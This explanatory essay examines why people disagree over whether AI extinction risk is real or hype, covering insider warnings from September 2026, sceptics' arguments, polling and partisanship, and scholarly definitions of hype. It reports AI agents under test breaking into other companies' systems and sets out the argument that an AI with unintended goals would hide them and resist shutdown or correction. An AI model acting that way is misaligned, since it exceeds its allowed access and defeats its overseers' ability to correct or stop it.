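# Why people disagree over whether the risk from advanced AI is real or hype

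## What the two sides disagree about

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects in some other way. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of the harms AI could do to whole societies, traces the worry from Samuel Butler's fiction in 1863 to the computer scientists Alan Turing, in 1951, and Norbert Wiener, in 1960. Some people now take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, including senior staff at the companies that build the most capable models. Others think such warnings are exaggerated, mistaken or commercially motivated. The two sides have argued for years and read much the same news, but they still disagree widely.

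### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons on X. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He accused both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards self-improving AI.

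Within a day Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger leads research there on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, quotes him putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest humans. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that more senior employees were more concerned.

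Support also came from outside the company. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw a meaningful risk given recent progress. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Several commentators called it advertising, including Serazio (2026) a month later in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*.

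The three researchers made slightly different claims. Coxon's best-known sentence describes what AI developers believe, so it could be true even if the developers are wrong. Marks said that extinction "could" happen. Only Hubinger gave a probability, and his decade runs to 2036, while Coxon's ends in 2030.

Their claims were also narrower than many readers thought. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, and that the worst they can do is hack into something and damage infrastructure, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Someone can therefore find today's chatbots harmless, or even dull, without contradicting him. Hubinger also distinguished between current and future models. Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. He complained that it was inadequate to the pressure around it, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher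 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out.

### The chain of claims

Serious concern about advanced AI depends on the claim that three things could happen in sequence: AI becomes far more capable than it is now, people either fail to control it or use it to do great harm, and the harm grows into a catastrophe.

One disagreement is over how capable AI must become to be dangerous. The strong version of the claim that the risk is real assumes superintelligence, usually reached through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can follow. The mathematician I. J. Good described that possibility in 1966. A weaker version assumes much less. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argued that AI could become a source of existential risk without reaching human level. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief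 scientist, made a similar point in a September 2026 passage quoted by CBS News. He said that AI need not match people at everything to be very dangerous, and only has to surpass them in enough abilities. An argument that superintelligence is impossible therefore doesn't refute the weaker version.

The claim about control goes back to Wiener, who worried that "the purpose put into the machine" might not be the purpose people actually had. In the modern form, which Richard Seymour sets out and then attacks in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), training may leave a system with a goal that its designers did not intend. Whatever the goal is, the system will pursue it better if nobody shuts it down or edits the goal, and if it has more resources. It therefore has reason to hide the goal until it is strong enough to act on it. Marks thinks the first step of this argument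 already applies to existing systems. In ABC Color's *Políticos y expertos alertan de riesgos de la IA* (2026), he says that developers cannot program models to act as intended and that models often misbehave seriously. His example is a series of hacks by AI agents, which are programs that use a model to choose and carry out actions. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, and Anthropic and Meta acknowledged hacks by their own systems soon afterwards.

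Seymour argues that a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, is a fixed mathematical function and has no goals. In his view, observers say that it "wants" something because this helps them predict its output, but a description of regular output cannot cause anything, let alone give rise to further goals such as self-preservation. People concerned about AI risk reply that their argument doesn't require the system to have an inner life. If a system reliably acts as though it wanted to avoid shutdown, the people trying to shut it down have the same problem whether or not it really wants anything. Seymour grants that describing systems as having goals helps predict their behavior well in a range of tested circumstances. The two sides still disagree about whether the pattern would hold in circumstances nobody has tested, especially those in which resistance would succeed.

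Loss of control is also only one way for things to go wrong. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five pathways, according to who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. Someone who finds the idea of AI rebelling absurd may still worry about an individual using AI to kill on a vast scale.

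Those who expect disaster usually argue that AI would kill people as a side effect, not out of hatred. A guest defending this argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking said that if powerful systems do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die. Sceptics often ask how this would happen, and Critch and Tsimerman wrote out their scenarios partly to answer that question. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, doubts that the insiders are well placed to answer it. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he thinks most of them know very little about the fields from which they expect extinction to come.

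Two people who disagree about only one claim in the chain can reach very different probabilities for the whole. The total is the probability of the first claim, multiplied by that of the second if the first is true, and by that of the third if both are true. Suppose Alice gives these 80%, 50% and 30%, for a total of 12%. Bob agrees with her about the last two but gives the first only 10%, so his total is 1.5%, an eighth of hers.

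Multiplying the probabilities of each condition for disaster tends to favour the sceptic, since every added condition lowers the estimated risk, but counting separate pathways to disaster raises it. Five independent pathways with a 3% chance each give about a 14% chance that at least one of them happens, and Critch and Tsimerman stress that humanity has to block all five. The two sides disagree partly over whether disaster requires many things to go wrong together or could happen in any one of several ways.

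People in AI circles call the final number p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. They often give it without a date or a definition of doom. Hubinger's figure is more specific than most because he named an outcome and a period, but it is still a personal degree of belief. The newsletter Big Technology says such figures are guesswork that looks like mathematics because of the percentage sign, and Talking Points Memo complains that nobody has a framework for assigning them. These criticisms are a fair warning against treating 10% as a measurement, but they give no reason to prefer 0.1%, which would also be guesswork.

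### Doubts about capability, danger and motive

Sceptics reject different parts of the case for AI risk. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, rejects the claims about capability. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he writes that agents built on LLMs cannot, on their own, become superintelligent and create existential risk, because the abilities of LLMs are more uneven and limited than company press releases suggest. He still considers these agents dangerous. He compares giving them more power to mounting Gatling guns on horses and letting them loose in Times Square, and he wants the companies to stop. He guesses that the researchers believe in a kind of technological salvation, and does not accuse them of lying.

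Emil Michael doubts the danger. At a defence-industry conference on 10 September, he attributed the alarm to fear of data centres and of change, and said that markets, cooperation within the industry and work with government could reduce the possible harms, according to 杨宸 in *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类”*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. He is unlikely to think AI is weak, since WTOP News' *Pentagon's chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026) describes him pressing for AI that could shoot down missiles and drones without waiting for a human operator. Trusting AI with such weapons doesn't mean he expects superintelligence, but he and Coxon disagree mainly about whether people can control powerful AI.

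The third doubt is about the motive behind the warnings. At a briefing in September 2026, Ramón López de Mántaras, founder of a Spanish institute for AI research, said he saw marketing, distraction and an attempt to shirk responsibility in them. According to SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026), he thinks giving models human qualities makes them look more powerful to investors and customers.

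His doubt overlaps with doubt about capability, since he thinks the models are less advanced than they appear. But a person can hold one doubt without the other, for example by thinking that AI could well kill everyone and also that companies use the danger to impress investors. Seymour holds a different combination of views, calling the warnings a sales pitch but saying that he does not doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger.

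Coxon's finances give neither side conclusive evidence. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he gave up a financial stake in the company. But he still holds equity in OpenAI.

People use the word "hype" for all of these doubts, so they often talk past one another. Newport mostly means inflated claims about what LLMs can do. Seymour objects to "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that feeds on hype. His main example is criticism that starts by using "goals" as a manner of speaking and ends up treating them as real causes of danger. The critics Axios cites mean that companies talk up their products to raise valuations and attract rules that favour them. A researcher who insists that he is sincere answers only this last charge about motives, and a chart of rising test scores is relevant only to Newport's complaint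 about capabilities.

### Why two camps are too few

Many people believe neither that AI will probably kill us nor that the risk is all marketing. Some, like Seymour, worry mainly about harms that are already here. Seymour also rejects the claim that a model could form goals of its own. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, also thinks that imaginary doomsdays distract the technology world, but he wants it to focus on a military danger between nuclear powers. He disputes which catastrophe people should worry about, rather than whether AI could lead to one.

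Others, such as Michael, expect AI to be powerful and think that people can manage it. Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre in Santiago de Compostela, takes a position between Michael's and that of people who are concerned about the risk. He told the SMC Spain briefing that there is no basis for claiming that the world is on the brink of an existential risk, but that AI is now capable and autonomous enough to justify worry about cybersecurity and the lack of regulation. He compared the industry to carmakers who keep adding engine power while nobody improves the roads.

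Some people who want faster development accept nearly everything the concerned say. According to Marks, developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe that less responsible rivals would otherwise build the technology less safely. On this view, the risk is real, but a developer that stopped alone would not prevent it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds a positive reason to build, which is that safe and powerful AI could help prevent other catastrophes. Even Ted Cruz, a US senator and a loud advocate of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails are needed, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

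Marcus is even harder to place because he thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon but still finds Coxon's account of the companies plausible and disconcerting. A poll that offered only "real" or "hype" as answers would not capture his view.

### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Neither Marks nor Newport disputes that the summer's hacks happened, but they draw different conclusions from them. Marks takes them as evidence that developers cannot make models behave. Newport takes them as evidence about one unusual arrangement, in which agents had hacking tools and few safety checks, and ran without human supervision, sometimes for days. He adds that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of ordinary coding agents and found no high-severity incidents.

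Some people don't fit the view that salaries explain the warnings and ignorance explains the scepticism. Christiano, a former government official, shares the concern, and Newport and Barro are sceptics who are hard to dismiss as uninformed.

Explaining why people hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. Philosophers call the mistake of assuming it does the genetic fallacy. AI could be as dangerous as Hubinger thinks even if Newport is right that a salvation ideology drives the AI companies and Michael is right that fear of change drives the public. Big Technology similarly argues that people who leave AI companies and speak out can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs, and that this deserves some weight but does not invalidate their warnings.

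Motives can weaken testimony as evidence. How much a warning should change a listener's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose a listener starts with a 2% estimate that the danger is real, and thinks an insider would be five times as likely to give the warning if the danger is real. She should move to about 9%. If she learns that the insider has a sales motive and decides he would have said the same thing either way, the ratio is one, and she should stay at 2% rather than drop to zero.

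The same holds for reassurance. Michael wants AI suppliers who will work with him on autonomous weapons, and his department is in a legal fight with Anthropic. Perhaps he would have dismissed Coxon's warning whether or not it was true. If so, his dismissal is no reason to lower or raise an estimate of the risk. Axios suggests that many people are indifferent to AI because they use it as a slightly better search engine, while those who build it watch it improve all day. That may well be why an office manager doubts the warnings, but she could still be right.

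## What the public believes, and whom it trusts

Five days after Coxon resigned, the London firm Public First began polling Americans about the danger he had described. It questioned 2,064 adults online for the news site Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, and 63% of them saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Journalists described this result in different ways. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), stayed close to the question. Landymore (2026) titled an article *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although the poll had not asked whether people were terrified. In a subheading of *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* ("Americans believe AI could destroy humanity"), Interfax reported that more than half of Americans were sure of it, although only 17% of the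 sample had answered "almost certain".

### Possible, likely, worrying, important

People can think an AI catastrophe is possible without thinking it likely. Those who think it likely may still feel little concern, perhaps because they expect it long after their deaths. Others are concerned but still vote based on the cost of rent. Pollsters ask about all four: possibility, likelihood, concern and voting priorities. The answers differ so much that people in the same country can seem panicked or indifferent, depending on the question.

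The easiest claim to agree with is that AI could be dangerous. In Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% of respondents said yes and 17% said no when asked whether in the next few years "AI could be used in ways that are dangerous", with weapons of mass destruction and blackmail given as examples. Politico's poll a year later also produced a figure of 63%, but a respondent to the Demand Progress survey could say yes because she expected a chatbot to blackmail somebody. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to do significant harm to humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. An optimist who expects proper safeguards can agree with that. Both organisations campaign for tighter control of AI, and both used wording that is hard to reject.

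Fewer people say yes when pollsters ask whether extinction is likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% said that humanity would likely go extinct because of AI (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The poll preceded the summer's hacks and the September warnings, so opinion may have shifted by the time of Politico's poll. But the wording alone could explain much of the difference. For example, Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, could call that a moderate or even a significant risk and still truthfully tell The Argument that extinction isn't likely.

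Answers about concern are harder to interpret. YouGov, a polling company, has asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* objected that the question is ambiguous. Respondents could answer with how worried they are, given how probable they think the outcome is, or with how bad they think it would be, and most people would presumably call it very bad.

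Many people worry about human extinction without thinking it likely soon. In 2023 YouGov found that 62% of adults under 30 were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, but only 30% thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years. Among people aged 65 and over, the figures were 29% and 13%. The ten-year limit explains some of the gap, since a person can reasonably worry about something that might happen in 2050.

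Concern about AI is lowest when pollsters ask voters which issues matter most to them. Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their top two issues, while 25% thought extinction from AI likely but left it off that list. More than nine in ten of those who expect extinction therefore left AI off their list, and only about a third of the voters who included it think extinction likely. The others may be thinking of their jobs. Political scientists would say that the issue has low salience. Voters who expect extinction but didn't list AI may still care about it, despite the "don't care" in Jain's title, because the list had room for only two issues.

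### The polls of September 2026

Politico's 63% combines the 17% who chose "almost certain" with the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. According to Interfax, another 15% thought the risk very small, 7% thought there was none, and 15% could not answer. Without the moderate group, the headline figure would have been 37%.

The 17% are also odd because they made a stronger claim than Coxon, Hubinger or Marks did. Some of them may have been expressing anger at AI rather than making a forecast. Online samples also contain a few people who will choose almost anything. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 3% chose a zombie apocalypse and 2% an alien invasion. Such answers could account for two or three of the 17 points, but hardly all of them.

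Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports a higher figure. It found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The sample was 1,202 people, according to Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. The ten-point difference from the figure two weeks earlier does not show that fear grew, because "could potentially threaten" is a very low bar and "somewhat concerned" is a mild answer. Quinnipiac got a much lower number in an earlier poll that made people choose between AI threatening humanity and AI helping it. In that poll 54% chose the threat, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*.

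Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. The September warnings were mainly about AI that its makers cannot control, so many of the 73% may have had a different danger in mind, such as the one Critch and Tsimerman describe, in which a state or an individual kills with AI. Even so, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

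What people want done depends just as much on the options pollsters give them. When Public First offered two positions, 48% agreed that AI is already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% agreed that development should continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. A CBS News headline likewise reported a wish to slow AI but not stop it. Campaigners and their opponents can therefore both cite good polls, one side to say that half the country wants a pause and the other to say that fewer than a third want a halt.

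### Trust in the people who give the warnings

Doubt about AI leaders' motives is common among commentators, but it is a minority view among the American public. In Politico's poll, 26% thought that AI leaders talk about AI killing humanity as marketing, to make their products seem more powerful or important. About half thought that the leaders genuinely believe what they say.

Yet Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans have no trust at all in the leaders, another 29% have not so much, and 3% have a lot. People can think a leader believes his own warnings without trusting him to act well on them. Coxon's complaint was that people at the AI companies believe in the danger and race ahead anyway. Someone who accepts that will think the warnings are honest and the companies are untrustworthy.

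Distrust of AI companies could lead people to discount the companies' warnings, or to discount their assurances that they can keep powerful AI under control. The public's views on rules suggest that doubting the assurances is more common. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The Institute argues for AI safety policy, so its figure alone would deserve some suspicion, but Quinnipiac, which does not, found a similar majority for a similar demand.

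Much of the public doesn't trust politicians to handle AI either. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from late February and early March, reported by The Washington Times (2026), 33% called both parties inadequate on AI policy and 24% saw little difference between them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities across the political spectrum say the government has done too little. In a spring survey of 1,099 adults by YouGov (2026), 47% trusted AI itself at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23% trusted it that much to make ethical decisions.

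### Whether concern has grown

Americans' general unease about AI has barely changed since the summer of 2023. The Pew Research Center (2026) asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who are more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52% in the summer of 2023. In later surveys it was 51%, 50% and, in June 2026, 52%, although AI had improved a great deal in those three years.

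Pew's latest survey predates the July hacks, but Quinnipiac polled Americans both before and after them. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). So a summer of break-ins by AI agents and a week of extinction warnings did not noticeably change how people expect AI to affect their daily lives.

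More specific fears have changed. Pew found that the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Fear of extinction is harder to track because pollsters keep changing the question. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI are rare. YouGov has one of the few comparisons over time of fears that AI will end humanity, and almost all of the change is on one side of politics.

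### Party and ideology

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals concerned that AI will cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives, it went from 45% to 44%. Conservatives were three points more likely than liberals to be concerned in 2023, but liberals are now 17 points more likely to be.

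Other polls suggest that the parties are closer than this. In June the AI Policy Institute found that majorities in both parties favoured mandatory safety standards for AI. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* interpreted Politico's poll as showing little difference between the parties. But in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey conducted from 18 to 21 September, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious. The table shows the results on risk beside those from the question about causes of extinction, which also covered climate change.

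| Pollster | Answer | Left | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% | 10 |
| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% | 17 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% | 24 |
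| YouGov, August 2025 | AI is one of the three likeliest causes of extinction | Democrats 12% | Republicans 18% | −6 |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Climate change is one of the three likeliest causes | Democrats 56% | Republicans 12% | 44 |

Part of the explanation is that "liberal" and "Democrat" are different groups, and many Democrats call themselves moderate. Comparing liberals with conservatives leaves out the moderates, so it usually shows a wider gap than comparing the parties does. People also change labels, so the liberals of 2026 are not exactly the same people as the liberals of 2023.

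The kind of question probably matters more. Harris and Trump voters made quite similar predictions, with 17% on each side thinking it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). The gap widens when pollsters ask how concerned people are or how serious the risks are. The answers are judgements about how much something matters and, perhaps, whether the government should step in. If that is right, Americans on the left and right disagree less about what AI will do than about how alarmed to be. But this compares polls with different samples, and asking the same people all these questions in one survey would give much better evidence.

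The 17-point gap is real, but it predicts little about any one person. Someone who knew only whether a stranger was liberal or conservative, and had to guess whether the stranger was concerned about AI ending humanity, would do best to guess "yes" for liberals and "no" for conservatives. With equal numbers of each, those guesses would be right a little under 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Concern could therefore have become more partisan while party remains a poor guide to it.

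### Group values and political leaders

Climate change shows how far apart the parties can get over a risk. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, attributes such gaps to what he calls cultural cognition, the tendency to judge risks in ways that fit the values of one's group. He thinks people have more reason to agree with their neighbours than to get the science right, because one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can cost him friends. Someone who values free enterprise will resist evidence of a danger that calls for regulating it, while someone who resents big business will easily accept the same evidence. Education doesn't prevent this, since educated people are better at finding arguments for what their side already thinks.

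In 2023, liberals were no more worried about AI than conservatives. By Kahan's theory they should have been, because rich private companies build AI and the usual proposed remedy is regulation. A defender of Kahan can answer that people can't divide politically over a risk until it has acquired a political meaning, and that AI had not yet acquired one. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory more useful for explaining a political gap afterwards than for predicting when one will appear.

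Elite cues may explain the timing. Most people don't have time to study an issue like AI risk, so they take their position from politicians they already trust. On this account, a party gap opens when leaders publicly disagree and stays small while they agree or keep quiet. More than half of voters in the NBC poll either thought both parties inadequate or saw little difference between them, which suggests that the cues on AI were weak in early 2026.

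By September, politicians were giving voters much clearer cues. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea because he wants America to lead the AI race. Trump's voters only partly agreed with him. In Politico's poll a few days later, 60% of them saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and slightly more of them wanted a pause in development (44%) than wanted it to continue (40%). Harris voters favored a pause by 58% to 28%.

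This isn't good evidence against the theory yet, because a few days is very little time for a cue to work and Republicans were hearing different things from people on their own side. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a meeting in Washington that week, headlined by Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, at which speakers demanded a tougher response to AI. A conservative who distrusts Sanders could hear a similar message from Bannon, an alternative that conservatives rarely have on climate change.

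If Trump's reassurance were the main cause of the change since 2023, though, conservatives should have become less worried. Instead, their level of worry stayed the same while liberals became more worried. Perhaps three years of progress in AI would have alarmed both groups equally without Trump's influence on conservatives. Or perhaps liberals reacted against Trump and the businessmen who build AI. Sanders told the meeting that a handful of the richest people in the world make virtually all the decisions about AI. A speech like that gives the danger the kind of meaning that Kahan's theory requires, so political influence and personal values may be parts of one explanation. Politicians may tell people which side an issue belongs to, and people may then judge it according to their values.

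Worry has also risen in Britain, where few voters look to Sanders or Trump for guidance. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after the same week of warnings.

Public opinion on AI most resembles opinion on climate change when the issue is AI's effect on the environment. In 2025 the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* compared party differences in environmental concern across several industries and found the smallest, 13 points, for AI. A later Associated Press poll, reported by Common Dreams, found about two-thirds of Democrats extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, compared with about four in ten Republicans. The two polls set different thresholds for concern, so the difference between their party gaps, 13 points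 and roughly 25, doesn't properly measure the change. But the rise among Democrats comes from the Associated Press's own series. Environmental concern may be drawing attitudes to AI into the climate dispute, even though about 60% of voters in all parties support limits on new data centres.

### Where the gap lies

The public and the experts are each divided over the risk. In Politico's poll, 37% saw a significant risk or near certainty, and 22% saw a very small risk or none. People who have worked in the technology industry are also divided. In an undated YouGov survey, 43% of them were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, will end the human race, and 51% were unconcerned. Among all Americans, 41% were concerned. Most of those workers aren't AI researchers, but researchers and other specialists are split as well, as Hubinger and Newport show.

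Age may divide people more than party does. In YouGov's 2023 survey, concern about human extinction from any cause was 33 points higher among adults under 30 than among those 65 and over. That gap is larger than any party gap on AI in the table.

Adults who scored high on the Future of Life Institute's test of AI knowledge were more likely to consider the risks a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. This may not mean that knowledge explains the difference, because the test covered whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to avoid shutdown. People who already worry about AI are more likely to have read about these things, so some of them may have scored high because of their worry.

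Much of the public does differ in one respect from experts who are concerned about extinction. Those experts usually begin from the claim that AI will become far more capable, which most Americans don't seem to expect. In its spring survey, YouGov asked people to compare AI with professionals at a range of tasks, now and in ten years. In scientific research, 26% thought AI was already better, and only 28% expected it to be better in a decade. The figures were 34% and 37% for creating software, and 12% and 14% for running a business.

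Many of the people who see a moderate or significant risk to humanity, then, probably haven't accepted Coxon and Hubinger's argument. They may fear what other people will do with AI, or they may distrust the companies. The 28% who expect AI to outdo scientists may also be largely the same people as the 27% who told The Argument that extinction is likely. If so, a quarter of the public would roughly share the view of the worried researchers, and the rest of the 63% would have other reasons for their unease.

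## What hype means, and when a warning counts as hype

About a quarter of Americans think AI leaders' talk of extinction is marketing, and sceptics often call it hype. Scholars who study hype don't agree on what the word means. Some define it by how much evidence a claim has, some by how people promote the claim, and some by what people do once they believe it. A warning about AI can therefore be hype by one definition and not by another.

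### Evidence, promotion and expectation

Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, defines AI hype as any claim about what a system is or can do that lacks support from experiments or rigorous theory. The experiments must be reproducible, the results must hold outside the original setting, and the description must be exact, so a high score on a multiple-choice test doesn't count as "language understanding". By this standard, Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is hype, but so are almost all forecasts of things that have never happened, including reassuring ones. The definition therefore works better for claims about existing systems than for predictions.

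In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022) defines hype as an inappropriate exaggeration of benefits, and calls the inappropriate exaggeration of dangers "alarmism". She accepts that all predictions go beyond the evidence. Whether an exaggeration is inappropriate is partly a value judgement, because it depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Her example is Patricia Hunt, a biologist who discovered in 1998 that BPA, a chemical leaching from plastic cages, was damaging the eggs of her mice. Hunt warned the public about BPA in baby bottles when she had only limited results from mice, and the plastics industry called her an alarmist. Intemann thinks limited evidence can justify a warning when babies may be at risk.

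If she is right, two people could agree on all the evidence about AI and still disagree about whether Coxon is an alarmist. Her view need not excuse every warning of extinction, however bad extinction would be, because unnecessary warnings also do harm. In 1995 news services reported that a common type of blood-pressure drug might raise the risk of a heart attack by 60%. They left out that the danger was mainly to people who already had heart disease, and some patients stopped taking their medicine.

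Other definitions don't depend on whether the claim is exaggerated. *Notes on Hype* (Powers, 2012) discusses Peter Vasterman, who defines a "media-hype" as a wave of news that starts with one event and then feeds on itself. Vasterman thinks researchers can identify such a wave without first deciding whether it was warranted. The coverage of Coxon's resignation could therefore be a media-hype even if everything he wrote was true. Powers herself describes hype as anticipation that promotion creates and that ends in a crisis when the thing promoted can't deliver. Her definition fits an album or a gadget better than a warning, since few people would be disappointed if a predicted catastrophe didn't happen.

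Sociologists of expectations study how predictions affect the present. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) propose studying how people use pictures of the future to gather money, coordinate work and manage uncertainty, instead of trying to predict the future. Such pictures are "performative", which Nerlich (2017) explains as meaning that they prompt actions now, such as investments, that bring the imagined future into the present. AI warnings also prompt action, persuading researchers to work on alignment and Senator Sanders to propose a ban on developing superintelligence. But unlike a promise, which may help to make itself true by attracting effort, a warning may attract effort that helps prevent what it predicts.

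People who call a warning hype often show that it fits one definition of the word and then conclude that it fits another. They point out that the warning attracts money or attention and wrongly infer that it has no evidence behind it, even though most successful predictions attract money or attention too.

### Fears taken from sales claims

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, described critical hype in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. Critics do this when they accept a promoter's exaggerated account of a technology but turn the promised benefits into dangers. They mean to attack the product but help convince people that it is powerful. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* later applied the idea to AI.

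Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, notes that software that is supposed to read emotions from faces relies on the idea that an expression reliably reveals a feeling, which psychologists have repeatedly rejected. A critic who complains only that the software is biased against some groups implies that it would work without the bias. Sharma wants critics to ask first whether a system works at all. An early draft of the European Union's AI Act would only have required companies to tell people when they were using emotion recognition. Campaigners objected that this could legitimise a practice with almost no scientific basis, and the final law banned it in workplaces and education, with some exceptions.

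How well Vinsel's charge fits an AI warning depends on whether the feared ability exists. It would fit a warning that cameras will soon read our secret feelings, but not a warning that AI agents could break into a company's computers, since AI agents did that in July. Extinction warnings are harder to judge because superintelligence doesn't exist and the two sides disagree about whether anyone can build it. Calling these warnings critical hype assumes that nobody can, or at least not soon, so the charge will convince people who already doubt AI's capability but not others.

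The charge also implies that the fear started with the promoters, but Wiener was worried in 1960, decades before companies sold chatbots. Still, some of today's promoters do spread both hope and fear. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* pointed out in 2023 that Elon Musk, known for grand promises about his own technology, was also one of the loudest voices warning of an AI apocalypse, though it added that he might have believed his own warnings.

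Vinsel also complains about wasted attention. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* describes a later essay in which he criticises scholars for studying heavily promoted technologies that few people use yet, when other technologies are hurting people now. Some critics of the AI industry think his followers have taken the criticism of hype too far. Blix and Glimmer argue in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that calling AI a scam, or calling talk of doom advertising, is a dangerously inadequate way to understand what is happening. They are concerned about present harms, including an unfolding crisis over jobs.

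### Promises without a deadline

"Hype" usually refers to a wave of rising expectations that often collapses when the technology falls short, as *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin, 2025) explains. Hype about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a human can, has lasted much longer than ordinary hype. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) calls it "deep hype" because the promises are so large and so far off that almost nobody can check them now.

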